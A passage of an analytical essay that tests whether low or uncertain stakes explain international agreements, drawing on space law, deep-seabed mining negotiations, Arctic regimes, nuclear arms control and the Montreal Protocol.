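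These findings weaken the inference that the General Assembly voted unanimously because countries were unsure who would gain. Many countries expected the rich ones to gain most and had little chance to change the terms. Their lack of influence explains why they did not block the treaty, but not why Washington and Moscow agreed with each other. Buono's evidence suggests that the two governments did so partly for immediate political benefits. Rusk wanted to show that the superpowers could cooperate during the Vietnam War, and officials in both capitals could present the treaty as progress on disarmament.

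Fear of competition was another reason. A letter in Arms Control Today, *Outer Space Treaty May Ban Strike Weapons*, calls the agreement a "nonarmament" treaty, meaning that it was intended to prevent military competition before it started. Because outer space had little value at the time, states could pursue this aim without giving up much, much as Dulles could in Antarctica.

### The Moon Agreement

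The treaty did not mention minerals, which led to a second negotiation in the 1970s. On 5 December 1979, the General Assembly adopted the resulting Moon Agreement without a vote. Article 11 declares the Moon and its natural resources the common heritage of mankind. The parties commit to setting up an international regime for mining when mining is about to become feasible. They are to share the benefits equitably, with special consideration for developing countries and for countries that contributed to exploring the Moon.

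The Moon Agreement had only 17 parties after Saudi Arabia left it in January 2024, and the United States, the Soviet Union and China never signed it. The Outer Space Treaty has 118 parties, according to *The Outer Space Treaty Won't Save Us From Ourselves* (Barentine and Venkatesan, 2026). On a simple reading of premises 1 to 3, the Moon Agreement should have been easy to reach, because lunar mining was at least decades away, no company was doing it, and nobody knew whether the Moon contained anything worth bringing back.

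American diplomats had helped negotiate the agreement, but opposition at home stopped their government from signing. The L5 Society, a group of a few thousand people who wanted humans to live in space, hired Leigh Ratiner, a Washington lawyer who had worked on the law of the sea. The society argued that no company would invest in mining if an unknown international body might later take a share of the profits. United Technologies, an aerospace company, also campaigned against the agreement. Senators Frank Church and Jacob Javits, the leading Democrat and Republican on the Foreign Relations Committee, asked the administration not to sign.

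The L5 Society's campaign is evidence against the idea that opposition appears only once people profit from an activity. No lunar mining company existed, and most of the society's members could not expect to own one. They had strong beliefs about the future and enough money to hire a lobbyist. They won with little effort because almost nobody in Washington was working for the other side. An activity's low present value can reduce support for an agreement as well as opposition to it.

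Governments also had little to gain by joining. The Outer Space Treaty already banned territorial claims and military bases on the Moon, so a new party would get no immediate protection. It would mainly be committing to negotiate mining rules it could not predict. For a developing country, the possible income was too distant to justify an argument with the United States.

Finally, countries had some idea of who was likely to gain most from mining the Moon. In 1979 the United States was the only country that had landed people there, and the Soviet Union was the only other country that had brought back samples. Neither knew what mining would yield, but both could expect to do better under free access than under rules that required them to share. *The Province of All Mankind* reports that both defended a right to exploit the Moon's resources, and that this conflict with poorer countries wrecked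 the agreement.

The two superpowers were as far ahead of everyone else in 1967 as they were at the time of the Moon Agreement, so a defender of premise 3 can't discount that agreement just because the leaders had some idea who would gain. The cases differ mainly in the treaties' terms. The Outer Space Treaty stopped each superpower from excluding the other and let both use their lead, whereas the Moon Agreement would have made them share the benefits of that lead. This fits Krasner's argument about power, discussed earlier, better than it fits a veil of uncertainty.

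### When mining began to look possible

The Outer Space Treaty left open whether anyone can own resources extracted in space, and some governments have since answered that question themselves. In 2015 the United States passed a law allowing its citizens to own and sell resources they extract from asteroids or the Moon. Luxembourg followed in 2017, the United Arab Emirates in 2019 and Japan in 2021. Supporters compare this to fishing on the high seas, where a crew can own its catch without owning the sea. Critics reply that a right to remove everything valuable from a place is hard to distinguish from owning it.

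The Artemis Accords, a set of non-binding principles for exploring the Moon and beyond, likewise state that extracting resources is not in itself national appropriation. They also provide for safety zones, in which countries tell one another where they are working to avoid harmful interference. NASA and the State Department launched the Accords in October 2020 with eight signatories, and 56 countries had signed by July 2025. Russia and China have not signed and are planning a lunar base of their own. Saudi Arabia signed in 2022 and gave notice a few months later that it would leave the Moon Agreement.

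Nobody is yet mining in space at a profit. In 2020 NASA offered several companies a total of about $25,000 to collect small amounts of lunar soil and transfer ownership to the agency, mainly to establish that such a sale was possible. So governments began to secure rights for their companies well before the resources had much market value. This suggests that low present value may stop making agreement easy once companies start raising money, which can happen long before they have any revenue.

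### Is space still behind a veil?

In RAND's *Outer Space and the Veil of Ignorance* (2022), Douglas Ligor and Luke Matthews argue that governments can still write fair rules for parts of space because nobody knows who will benefit. They borrow Rawls's term, but their idea is closer to Young's veil of uncertainty.

Their first example is debris, such as dead satellites and fragments from collisions. They accept that countries will not agree to pay for cleanup in proportion to the debris they have already left, because everyone knows who left it. But they think countries might agree to pay in proportion to their future debris. Their second example is asteroid mining. Few asteroids with valuable minerals pass near the Earth, so there will probably be few winners, and nobody knows who they will be. They suggest a body like the International Seabed Authority to share the profits after the miners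 have recovered their costs.

The uncertainty about debris is smaller than this suggests. Barentine and Venkatesan report that the United States made more than half of all launches to low Earth orbit in 2025 and operates a clear majority of active satellites. Launches are an imperfect guide to debris, but American officials could reasonably guess who would pay most in the first years of such a scheme. Later years are harder to predict, since RAND's own figures include nearly 13,000 planned Chinese satellites, about as many as the American company SpaceX had licences to add.

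Nobody knows who will win at space mining, but the likely candidates are already clear. A country with no rockets gains from sharing whoever wins, while one with several mining companies may prefer to compete without an agreement to share. The proposal to share also resembles the Moon Agreement, which the leading countries rejected even though mining was then further in the future and they had no mining companies to protect.

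Another difficulty is that, by the article's own account, governments have agreed on no new binding, broadly supported rules for space since 1976. If they have been behind a veil all that time, the veil has not been enough to produce rules. Ligor and Matthews could answer that there was little need for rules until recently, since orbits were not crowded and nobody could reach an asteroid. That seems fair, but it means that uncertainty helps only when governments also have a problem they want to solve soon. Debris is now such a problem, because any operator can lose a satellite to it, but asteroid mining still is not.

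## Were the stakes in the deep seabed low and unknown during the law of the sea talks?

On 1 November 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, told a committee of the General Assembly that the ocean floor held far more mineral wealth than dry land. He thought large-scale mining was imminent and wanted governments to consider international control before the most advanced countries divided the seabed among themselves. The seabed talks grew out of this speech. Premise 1 therefore fits the talks badly, because the participating governments had heard a forecast of enormous mineral wealth.

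### What Pardo told governments

Most of Pardo's mineral figures came from *The Mineral Resources of the Sea*, a 1965 book by the mining engineer John Mero. Its most striking estimates are for manganese nodules, potato-shaped lumps on the deep ocean floor that contain manganese, nickel, copper and cobalt. Pardo read out Mero's estimates for the Pacific, according to the UN General Assembly's *First Committee, 1515th Meeting* (1967).

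| Metal | Amount in Pacific nodules | Years of supply at 1960 consumption | Years of known supply on land |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manganese | 358 billion tons | 400,000 | 100 |
| Nickel | 14.7 billion tons | 150,000 | 100 |
| Copper | 7.9 billion tons | 6,000 | 40 |
| Cobalt | 5.2 billion tons | 200,000 | 40 |

The amount of nodules was very uncertain, with estimates for the whole Pacific running from 90 billion to 1.7 trillion tons. But even if the lowest estimate was right and there was proportionally less metal, the copper would have lasted more than 300 years. The important uncertainty was the cost of lifting nodules from several kilometres down. Mero thought a company could mine, ship and process a ton for $28.50 and recover metal worth $40 to $100, leaving it $11.50 to $71.50.

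When the committee met again that afternoon, Pardo estimated that an international agency created in 1970 could be collecting about $6 billion a year by 1975, and would have at least $5 billion left for poor countries after expenses. Nodules alone could hardly have produced that much, since even if the agency had taken the miners' entire margin, it would have needed between 70 million and 435 million tons a year to raise $5 billion. But Pardo assumed that national control would end at a depth of about 200 metres or 12 miles from the coast, so his agency would also have had the oil and gas beyond those limits.

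Pardo also thought the seabed had great military value. He described missiles on the ocean floor and devices for tracking submarines, and warned that some countries might seek "near-unbreakable world dominance" by controlling the seabed.

Premise 2 is also doubtful, because Pardo's listeners had a good idea who would gain. He predicted that without international control the benefits would go to "less than a handful of nations", the ones with the technology. He also warned metal-exporting countries that cheap supplies from the seabed would hold down metal prices. Nobody knew how large these gains and losses would be, but many governments could tell whether they would gain or lose.

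Some people doubted that the seabed's riches would be available soon. Pardo quoted an American congressman who saw no need to hurry and feared that new legal barriers would discourage investment before anyone had developed the technology. As with the Moon Agreement later, some people opposed limits before there was an industry to protect.

### What companies planned and what they mined

In 1970 Mero expected five nodule mines by 1975 and perhaps 50 by 2000. Glassner (1976), in *The Illusory Treasure of Davy Jones' Locker*, noted that there were still none and thought the first would probably not open before 1980. He added that companies could not calculate their costs accurately until somebody had mined on a large scale.

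Three international groups, led by Tenneco, Kennecott and International Nickel, had nevertheless each spent $20 million to $30 million by then. Each proposed to spend $150 million to $200 million before production began, by 1985, at two to three million tons a year. In November 1974 Tenneco's subsidiary Deepsea Ventures asked the State Department to protect its exclusive claim to 60,000 square kilometres of the Pacific floor, 1,000 kilometres from the nearest island.

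The American government had its own reasons for interest in seabed minerals. The Texas Observer (1974) reported that the country imported 98 percent of its manganese ore and 92 percent of its cobalt. In 1975 and 1976 the House Committee on Merchant Marine and Fisheries held hearings on bills to promote seabed mining before an international regime existed (*Deep Seabed Mining*, 1976). In 1980 Congress passed a law allowing the government to license such mining.

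Half a century later, commercial mining of the international seabed has still not begun. In hindsight, the nodules had a low present value, but governments negotiated based on the forecasts. Developing countries wanted the common heritage principle because they expected a large income from it, so for them high stakes were a reason to seek an agreement.

### From principles to mining rules

The General Assembly and the law of the sea conference voted on increasingly detailed texts, including a separate arms treaty.

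| Text | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium on exploitation, 1969 | 62 | 28 | 28 |
| Seabed arms treaty, 1970 | 104 | 2 | 2 |
| Declaration of principles, 1970 | 108 | 0 | 14 |
| Law of the sea convention, 1982 | 130 | 4 | 17 |

The 1969 resolution called on states and companies not to exploit the international seabed until there was a regime for it. Pardo had suggested a moratorium two years earlier, according to Elisabeth Mann Borgese's introduction to Pardo (1975), *The Common Heritage*. *Secrets of the Deep* credits the draft to the Mexican and Brazilian ambassadors, and reports that most of the support came from developing countries while industrialised countries rejected the resolution.

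A year later, no state voted against the declaration of principles, and the United States supported it despite having opposed the moratorium. The votes differed because the moratorium asked governments to stop their companies at once, while the declaration left the rules for mining to a later treaty. Expectations about the nodules had not collapsed between the two votes.

The declaration also did not define where the common heritage began. UN General Assembly records show that in November 1969 governments still disagreed about whether they had to define the area before creating a regime for it. A coastal state could therefore accept the principle in 1970 and later claim much of the seabed for itself.

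Once the conference began to write mining rules, governments could see more clearly what they might lose. According to Lowe's *The International Seabed and the Single Negotiating Text*, countries that produced the same metals on land feared for their economies, countries whose companies might mine feared interference and lower profits, and landlocked and many developing states feared that the common heritage would lose its original meaning. United Nations records of the 1974 session in Caracas quote the American delegate Leigh Ratiner, who later lobbied against the Moon Agreement, as willing to help developing countries that mining would harm, but not if consumers had to pay artificially high prices.

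The conference dealt with part of this dispute through the "parallel system". A company applying for a mining site had to survey enough seabed for two mines and divide it into two parts of equal estimated value. The International Seabed Authority would choose one part to reserve for its own mining company or for developing countries, and the applicant would get the other. The applicant knew more about the nodules than the Authority did, but it had a reason to divide the site fairly because it might get either part. This resembles uncertainty about shares, except that the negotiators created the uncertainty themselves.

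Governments found it harder to agree on control over the system. They planned to review the system after twenty years, but in April 1979 they still disagreed about imposing a moratorium if the review conference deadlocked, according to the United Nations' *114th meeting* (1979).

By 1982 the likely miners were so well known that the conference gave special rights to "pioneer investors", and its resolution named France, India, Japan, the Soviet Union and four private consortia as eligible. In the United Nations' *178th meeting* (1982), Japan's delegate accepted the scheme but argued that 150,000 square kilometres per pioneer was too much and preferred 60,000 or 80,000, so that more companies could take part.

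Agreement was still possible once states knew who the miners were. France, Japan, Canada and India all had mining interests and voted for the convention. Of the four governments that voted against it, only the United States objected mainly to the mining rules. Turkey and Venezuela were more concerned about maritime boundaries, and Israel objected to provisions involving the Palestine Liberation Organization. The rise from no votes against in 1970 to four in 1982 is therefore even weaker evidence for premise 3 than it first seemed.

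Abstentions and ratifications are better evidence. The major industrial powers that abstained had mining interests, and nearly all of the first sixty ratifications came from developing countries. Agreement was weaker among the states most likely to mine, though this may only be because they disliked the terms.

### Weapons on the seabed

The seabed arms treaty opened for signature in February 1971, after less than two years of negotiation. It bans nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction, and their launchers and storage sites, on the seabed beyond a 12-mile coastal zone. In November 1969, Denmark said there was already substantial agreement on a draft, according to the UN General Assembly's *First Committee, 1683rd Meeting* (1969).

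The Soviet Union first proposed a ban on all military uses of the seabed. The United States refused, partly because its navy used listening devices on the ocean floor to track Soviet submarines. The treaty does not restrict those devices or the missile submarines that both countries had already built in large numbers. Because submarines can move, they are harder to target than missiles fixed to the seabed.

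So the superpowers gave up a weapon they had little use for and kept the ones they relied on, as they had in space. A party could also leave easily, on three months' notice, if it decided that extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests. These facts fit an explanation based on low present value much better than one based on uncertain shares, but they also fit a wish to avoid an expensive arms race.

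### How a cost model helped the talks on payments

Governments also had to decide how much a miner should pay the Authority. James Sebenius, who had worked in the American delegation, describes these negotiations in *Negotiating the Law of the Sea* (1984). In a group chaired by Tommy Koh of Singapore, developing countries at first wanted large payments, some of them early, while industrialised countries argued that heavy charges would stop companies from mining at all.

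Neither side could prove its case, because nobody had run a nodule mine. The governments did not know what the equipment would cost, how well it would work, or what metal prices would be over the decades a mine might operate, so each could pick assumptions that favoured its own proposal.

A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), led by J. D. Nyhart, had built a computer model of a hypothetical mine for the US government. Users entered assumptions about costs, prices and payments, and the model calculated the investor's rate of return. Outside the formal talks, Quaker and Methodist groups arranged meetings where delegates could question the team. The model's American funding could have made developing countries suspicious, but delegates came to trust it because they could examine its assumptions and because its results were awkward for both sides.

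Delegates could test when a miner should pay. For example, for a company that needs a 15 percent annual return, paying $60 million today is as costly as paying about $121 million in five years. The Authority could therefore collect more money in total, without making the mine less attractive, by waiting until the company had income.

The convention linked payments to profit. A mining company could choose a flat charge on the value of its metal, or a lower charge plus a share of the net proceeds from mining. That share started at 35 percent and could reach 70 percent once the company had recovered its investment and was earning a high return.

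A simplified example shows why such terms can help when two sides have different expectations. Suppose a mine will make either $20 million or $120 million a year before it pays the Authority. One proposal is a fixed annual fee of $30 million. The other is a share of the profit, 35 percent if the profit is low and 50 percent if it is high, so the Authority gets either $7 million or $60 million.

If the company thinks there is an 80 percent chance of low profits, it expects to pay an average of $17.6 million under the second proposal. If developing countries think there is an 80 percent chance of high profits, they expect the Authority to receive an average of $49.4 million. Both sides therefore prefer the second proposal to the fixed fee. If both sides put the chances at 50 percent, they would expect the same average payment of $33.5 million, and one side's average gain from switching would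 be the other's loss. The company might still prefer to switch to avoid losing money in a bad year.

Unlike pooling, this works because each side is confident in a different forecast. The terms also require the Authority to check the company's accounts, since it could report its profits at a refinery on land instead of at the mine.

A report to the conference in April 1979 said that the proposals from Koh's group had substantially improved the prospects for consensus. Uncertainty about the size of the stakes had been an obstacle, and governments reduced it with better information and flexible terms. They did so after the likely miners were known, which is more encouraging for bargains over visible stakes than premise 3 suggests.

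### Where the known fish and oil went

The convention also divided resources of much more certain value. Each coastal state received an exclusive economic zone up to 200 nautical miles from its coast, where it controls the fish, oil, gas and other resources. Glassner calculated that these zones would cover about 36 percent of the sea's area. The United Nations has estimated that about 87 percent of known and estimated undersea oil and gas and almost 99 percent of fisheries fall under national jurisdiction.

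In 1970 governments considered a much larger common heritage. Resources' *Draft Sea Bed Convention* describes an American proposal to limit coastal states' control of seabed resources to waters less than 200 metres deep. An international authority would have regulated the resources in deeper water and used its net revenue to help developing countries.

Oil companies were already preparing to move into deeper water. By the mid-1970s, 39 of 120 countries in a survey that Glassner cites had issued licences extending into water deeper than 200 metres, although no well there was producing oil yet. The rise in oil prices in 1973 made those licences more valuable. By 1976 governments broadly agreed on 200-mile zones, and the negotiating text let coastal states claim seabed even farther out where the continental margin was wide.

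The best evidence for premise 3 in the seabed case is that the same governments, at the same conference, kept the resources they knew to be valuable and shared those whose value was more doubtful. Their choice matches the prediction that states leave profitable activities out of an early agreement to share.

The comparison has a weakness, because the valuable resources were also closer to shore. The United States had claimed the resources of its continental shelf in 1945, and Chile and Peru had made 200-mile claims in 1947. Coastal states could patrol nearby waters, where their fishermen already worked, more easily than the middle of the Pacific. They might have demanded national zones even if the distant nodules had been equally valuable.

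The agreement also covered economic zones, where the stakes were large and visible and the winners were identifiable. Glassner found that only 35 countries would get half of the enclosed area, and that the United States would gain the most. Governments could still agree because the division largely followed what coastal states were already claiming. Naval powers accepted wider coastal control partly in return for guaranteed passage through straits. The high stakes encouraged governments to divide the resources instead of sharing them.

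Poor coastal countries led the campaign for wider zones, although rich countries gained more from them. Pardo had warned in 1967 that it was an "utter illusion" for poor countries to expect much from dividing the ocean floor, because they lacked the technology to exploit it. Many apparently preferred immediate control of nearby fish and oil to a share of distant mining income. That preference was reasonable if they doubted the income would come, but the wider zones removed most of the revenue Pardo had hoped to share.

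### The mining rules since 1982

The American refusal to sign in 1982 and the revision of the rules in 1994 suggest that the ban on national ownership was more durable than the detailed rules for mining. President Reagan's objections included compulsory technology transfers, production limits, and the possibility that other countries could later change the rules without American consent. The 1994 agreement kept the ban but, before anyone had mined, removed the production limits and compulsory transfers, guaranteed the United States a seat on the Authority's council if it joined, and dropped most of the payment schedule that Koh's group had negotiated. It passed in the General Assembly without a vote against, when metal prices had fallen and few people expected mining soon. The United States still did not join, partly because of remaining concerns about the mining rules, according to Mondaq's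 *NOAA Finalizes Changes To Deep Seabed Mining Regulations*.

In April 2025 President Trump issued an executive order directing the commerce secretary to expedite exploration licences and commercial recovery permits for deep-sea mining under the 1980 law, including for the international seabed. A Canadian firm, The Metals Company, then applied through an American subsidiary. In January 2026 the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, which runs the licensing system, began to let companies apply for an exploration licence and a mining permit together. Mondaq reported that the agency had never issued a commercial permit before then. By October the United States had begun to license commercial recovery in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, an area of the Pacific between Hawaii and Mexico, according to *The plume carries no flag* (Mathlouthi, 2026).

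The government is also preparing to lease seabed in American waters, where the common heritage rules do not apply. Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump's 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026) lists proposed lease sales off American Samoa in November and the Northern Mariana Islands in December. The governor of American Samoa opposes mining there as premature.

The International Seabed Authority has issued 31 exploration contracts, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026), but it has no rules for commercial mining. A&O Shearman's *Deep Sea Mining In 2026* (2026) reports that governments ended the March council meeting without agreeing on how to share benefits, who should be liable for damage, or how to compensate for environmental harm. The Authority's secretary-general wants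 to finish the rules by the end of 2026. A campaigner interviewed for Grist's *Indigenous rights, the environment, and international law* counted more than thirty unresolved disagreements.

The July meetings did not settle them either. Eco-Business reported in *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, extends disputed exploration deal* that the council postponed the rules and extended a disputed exploration contract. blue News' *Deep-sea mining* (2026) reported that more than 45 countries now support a moratorium. Mexico and Brazil, whose ambassadors drafted the 1969 resolution, are among them. The 1969 moratorium was meant to stop companies from mining before poor countries had secured their share, while supporters of the new one mainly want more research into environmental damage.

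The Authority is also investigating whether two subsidiaries of The Metals Company broke their contracts after the parent company turned to the American system. The subsidiaries have sued the Authority in the first contentious case to reach the tribunal's Seabed Disputes Chamber, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026).

The United States never joined the convention, so its licensing of seabed mining is an imperfect test of whether states keep early promises once a resource looks valuable. Whether a company can gain good title to nodules under an American licence is disputed. Mathlouthi argues that customary law still requires the United States to prevent pollution and assess environmental effects in advance. But the United States supported the 1970 declaration, which opposed any claim to the seabed or its resources that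 was incompatible with a future international regime, and it is now licensing mining outside the regime that was later created.

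## Do other treaties fit the pattern?

Antarctica, outer space and the seabed show that states can agree while stakes are small or uncertain, but not that this is why they agreed. Suppose governments take up 40 issues, 20 with small or uncertain stakes and 20 with large and visible ones, and five in each group lead to a treaty. Treaties are then equally likely in both groups, but someone who studies only three treaties from the first group will find small or uncertain stakes every time and may conclude that they caused the agreements.

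Dimitrov, Sprinz and colleagues (2007) complained in *International Nonregimes* that most comparative research on treaties covered only issues on which governments had reached agreement, so the field had "no control groups". For example, scholars credited networks of scientific experts with bringing about environmental treaties, yet experts were also active on the issue of coral reefs, on which governments had never opened formal talks. Theorists also expect the veil of uncertainty to produce treaties, and that claim likewise needs to be checked against issues on which governments reached no agreement.

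Only some missing treaties are useful comparisons. States have no treaty on street litter, for example, because they don't need one. Dimitrov and colleagues suggest counting an absence only if states could gain from cooperating and at least one other condition favours it. Deforestation qualifies, since governments began negotiating in 1990 and repeatedly failed to agree on a binding convention.

Hasenclever, Mayer and Rittberger (2000) point out in *Is Distributive Justice a Necessary Condition for a High Level of Regime Robustness?* that one clear counterexample refutes a claim that something is necessary. A single treaty over large, known stakes would therefore refute the strong version of premise 3. To test the weaker version, we have to compare how often states succeed when stakes are small or uncertain with how often they succeed when stakes are large and known.

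### The test in the Arctic

According to *Interests, Power, Knowledge* (Hasenclever, Mayer and Rittberger, 1996), Young proposed that bargaining over a new regime can succeed only under a veil of uncertainty. He and Gail Osherenko then led an international team that tested this hypothesis and others, such as that talks need effective leaders and terms that every party considers fair.

The results appeared in *Polar Politics*, a book edited by Young and Osherenko (1993). Its five case chapters cover fur seals, the Svalbard archipelago, polar bears, the ozone layer and Arctic haze. The Arctic haze chapter also covers cross-border air pollution more generally, on which governments signed a convention in 1979. Only the talks on Arctic haze produced no regime.

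Hasenclever and colleagues report that the team found contrary evidence for only two hypotheses, and in only one case each. They do not name the two, but at most one case can have contradicted the veil hypothesis. This is weaker support than it sounds, because nearly all the cases were successes. Every negotiation also involves some uncertainty, so a researcher looking for a veil will usually find one. Asking what governments were uncertain about in each case is more informative.

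The fur seal dispute was about an industry that already existed. The United States and Russia owned the main islands where North Pacific seals bred, while Canadian and Japanese ships hunted the animals at sea, killing many females and losing many of the seals they shot. After more than two decades of argument, the four sides agreed in 1911 to stop hunting at sea. In return, the United States and Russia each gave 15 percent of the skins taken on their islands to Canada and another 15 percent to Japan. Japan, which had a small breeding island of its own, gave 10 percent to each of the others.

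Nobody knew how quickly the herds would recover, so the total to be shared was uncertain. But each government knew who owned the islands and who had the ships, and the convention stated each government's share. Unless uncertainty about the total counts as a veil, this is a counterexample to Young's claim that agreement requires one. Side payments made agreement possible instead. Killing seals on land wasted fewer of them than killing them at sea, so the island owners could compensate the others and still be better off.

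Svalbard belonged to no state before the First World War, although companies from several countries were mining coal there. Talks before 1914 aimed at joint administration, but the war stopped them. The 1920 treaty instead gave the islands to Norway and let citizens of the other parties mine, hunt and fish on equal terms. Levy, Young and Zurn (1995), in *The Study of International Regimes*, use the case to show how an unrelated event can change a regime completely. Governments might well choose equal access if they did not know who would find the best coal, but the absence of defeated Germany and revolutionary Russia from the 1920 decision probably explains Norway's sovereignty better than uncertainty does.

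The polar bear agreement of 1973 required governments to give up little, and each could see what it was giving up. Greene (2016), in *The Role of Scientific Uncertainty in Polar Bear Conservation Policy*, describes overharvesting and trophy hunting as the main threat to the bears before global warming. The five Arctic countries that signed the agreement promised to prohibit most hunting, with an exception for local people using traditional methods. The Soviet Union had already banned hunting in 1956, and the United States had restricted it in 1972.

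The countries that would have had to pay to reduce Arctic haze were not the ones that would have gained most. Young (1989) explains in *The Arctic in World Affairs* that winds carry pollution north from industrial regions, and that in winter and spring it can reduce visibility in places more than Los Angeles smog does. Fewer than ten million people lived in the Arctic, while reducing the haze would have meant cleaning up factories and smelters far to the south. The failure to reach an agreement fits premise 3, since the polluters could tell that they would bear the costs. It also fits the simpler explanation that they had little to gain.

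Later work moved away from the strong version of the hypothesis. Levy and colleagues, now including Young, concluded that states can reach agreement by several routes, and that the search for necessary conditions would probably prove "frustrating and relatively fruitless". States sometimes look for joint gains without knowing what is possible, and sometimes strike deals with a clear sense of the options. Levy and colleagues also found little support for the theory that a regime needs one dominant state to create it.

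A team in Tübingen, Germany, counted agreements in a database of Cold War conflicts between Eastern and Western countries and found that the kind of stake mattered. According to Hasenclever and colleagues, the results supported the prediction that agreement is easier when each side cares only about how much it gets, as is often the case with trade, than when each side wants more than its rival, as with weapons. If that holds more widely, a large prize that both sides can enjoy may be easier to negotiate over than a small lead that only one can have.

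### The Baruch Plan

The dispute over atomic weapons was of the harder kind, because in 1946 only the United States had the bomb, and its use on two Japanese cities had shown everyone what was at stake. AI Safety Fundamentals' *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* includes an extract from a study of American attempts to put the technology under international control. The first plan, the Acheson–Lilienthal Report of March 1946, proposed a United Nations authority that would own all uranium mines, refineries and plants producing nuclear fuel. The authority would also supply fuel to national power stations and inspect them.

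In June Bernard Baruch, a financier appointed by President Truman, presented a revised plan to the United Nations. He had added a provision that no country could veto the punishment of a state that broke the rules. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of the ones it had, but only once the control system was working. The Soviet Union wanted governments to ban and destroy atomic weapons first and settle inspection afterwards. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American approach by 10 votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further because it needed Soviet consent.

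Each plan put its steps in an order that left one side exposed. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and halted its own bomb programme while the United States still had weapons. If the United States had then refused to give them up, the Soviet Union would have lost years of work. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was secretly building some. Either side might therefore have rejected the other's plan even if it preferred a world without atomic weapons.

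Governments feared atomic war, and the study attributes much of the plan's support to a widespread belief that any future major war would be atomic and would kill millions. They also did not know how long the American lead would last. Some American scientists expected the Soviet Union to need about five years to build a bomb, while General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime project, thought it might take twenty. The first Soviet test came in August 1949. In the pooling model, a leader that may soon lose its lead has a reason to share while it still can. That reason was evidently too weak here, partly because neither side could rely on the other to keep its promise.

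We cannot blame the failure on large stakes alone. The study also mentions secrecy and muddled policymaking, and the plan was far more intrusive than anything governments were then discussing for other weapons. A more modest proposal might have done better, although it would have made cheating easier.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

Twenty-two years later, governments did reach an agreement on nuclear weapons by asking much less of the countries that had them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and came into force in March 1970. It recognises only the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China as nuclear-weapon states, because only they had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. Every other party promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts inspections.

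Governments were not uncertain about which countries the treaty favored, because it in effect names those that may keep their weapons. A government that did not know whether it would be one of them would be unlikely to choose such a rule. Hasenclever and colleagues suggest that the treaty and its related agreements, which have lasted despite very unequal terms, may refute the idea that only a fair regime can last.

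States accepted those terms partly out of shared fear. In 1960 John F. Kennedy warned that as many as 20 countries might have nuclear weapons within four years. A country without the bomb could reasonably give up the chance of getting one if its neighbours did the same. Countries such as West Germany and Japan needed a bomb less because they had American protection. The treaty also promised non-nuclear states negotiations on disarmament and help with peaceful nuclear technology.

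Low present value also played a part, since most of the countries that joined had no realistic way to build a bomb in 1968 and gave up little by promising not to. Sweden, which had worked on a weapon, gave up more. India would have too, but it refused to join. Israel and Pakistan also stayed out. AI Safety Fundamentals counts nine states with nuclear weapons in 2023, three of which acquired them after the treaty came into force.

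The superpowers wrote most of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it served their interests. They gave up the right to pass nuclear weapons to other countries but kept their own, and the treaty set no date for disarmament. States can therefore agree when military stakes are huge and everyone knows who is ahead, but in this case the leaders were mainly limiting others. A similar agreement in 1946 would have let the United States keep its bombs while the Soviet Union promised never to build any, which Stalin would surely have refused.

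### The Montreal Protocol

The ozone treaty is better evidence that leaders will limit themselves. Manufacturers used gases called chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 two chemists proposed that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, which blocks ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer. Governments signed a convention in Vienna in March 1985, but it did not require them to cut CFCs. Two months later British scientists published evidence of severe ozone loss over Antarctica.

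The Montreal Protocol followed on 16 September 1987. It required industrialised countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Young had predicted that a crisis would help negotiators concentrate on their common interests, and Hasenclever and colleagues give the ozone hole as an example. The hole probably did add urgency, although when governments signed, scientists had not yet established that CFCs caused it.

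The industry and its main producers were easy to identify. The American company DuPont made more CFCs than anyone else, and European producers had a large export business that the European Community at first tried to protect. DuPont opposed regulation for years but announced in 1986 that it would support international limits. It believed it could develop substitutes if limits made CFCs scarce enough for customers to pay more for an alternative. An organised interest can therefore change sides if it expects to sell the replacement for its product.

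The United States also had reason to act alone. Its Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the cuts would cost the country about $21 billion. The benefits, mostly from preventing deaths from skin cancer, would exceed $1.3 trillion even if no other country took part. The estimate covered many decades and depended on how the agency valued future lives, but the benefits would still have exceeded the costs if the agency had overstated them fiftyfold. A government in that position can accept a limit even when it knows its own stakes, but it still needs a way to get others to join.

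The protocol did this partly through trade. It required parties to stop importing CFCs, and later certain products containing them, from countries that stayed out. Suppose a country could save 3 units a year by refusing to join, but its trade in these goods is worth 10 units a year. If the parties account for 20 percent of that trade, it loses 2 units by staying out but still gains 1 overall. If they account for 60 percent, it loses 6 and would do better to join. Each new member raises the percentage for those still outside, so a large enough initial group can bring in the rest. In the pollution models described earlier, by contrast, an outsider benefited from other countries' cuts and lost nothing by staying out.

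Trade measures were not enough to bring in poorer countries that planned to use more refrigerators. The protocol gave them an extra ten years to comply, and in 1990 the parties created a fund to help pay for their switch to substitutes. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Both could see what the treaty would cost them, and the fund covered part of it.

### Recent agreements made early

Some newer treaties fit the original argument more closely. In a chapter excerpted by AI Safety Fundamentals, the defence analyst Paul Scharre argues that doubt about a new weapon's usefulness can make it easier to ban, because states may not want to risk an arms race for something that might not work. His examples are weapons that alter the environment, which governments banned in 1977, and lasers designed to blind people, which they banned in 1995. He adds that uncertainty can also make a ban harder,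 because governments may not understand how terrible a weapon is until somebody uses it.

The Central Arctic Ocean fisheries agreement is perhaps the clearest recent case. Nine countries and the European Union signed it in October 2018, and it came into force in June 2021. It covers about 2.8 million square kilometres of international waters around the North Pole, where nobody has ever fished commercially. The parties agreed not to allow commercial fishing there until they know more about the ecosystem and have rules for managing the fishing.

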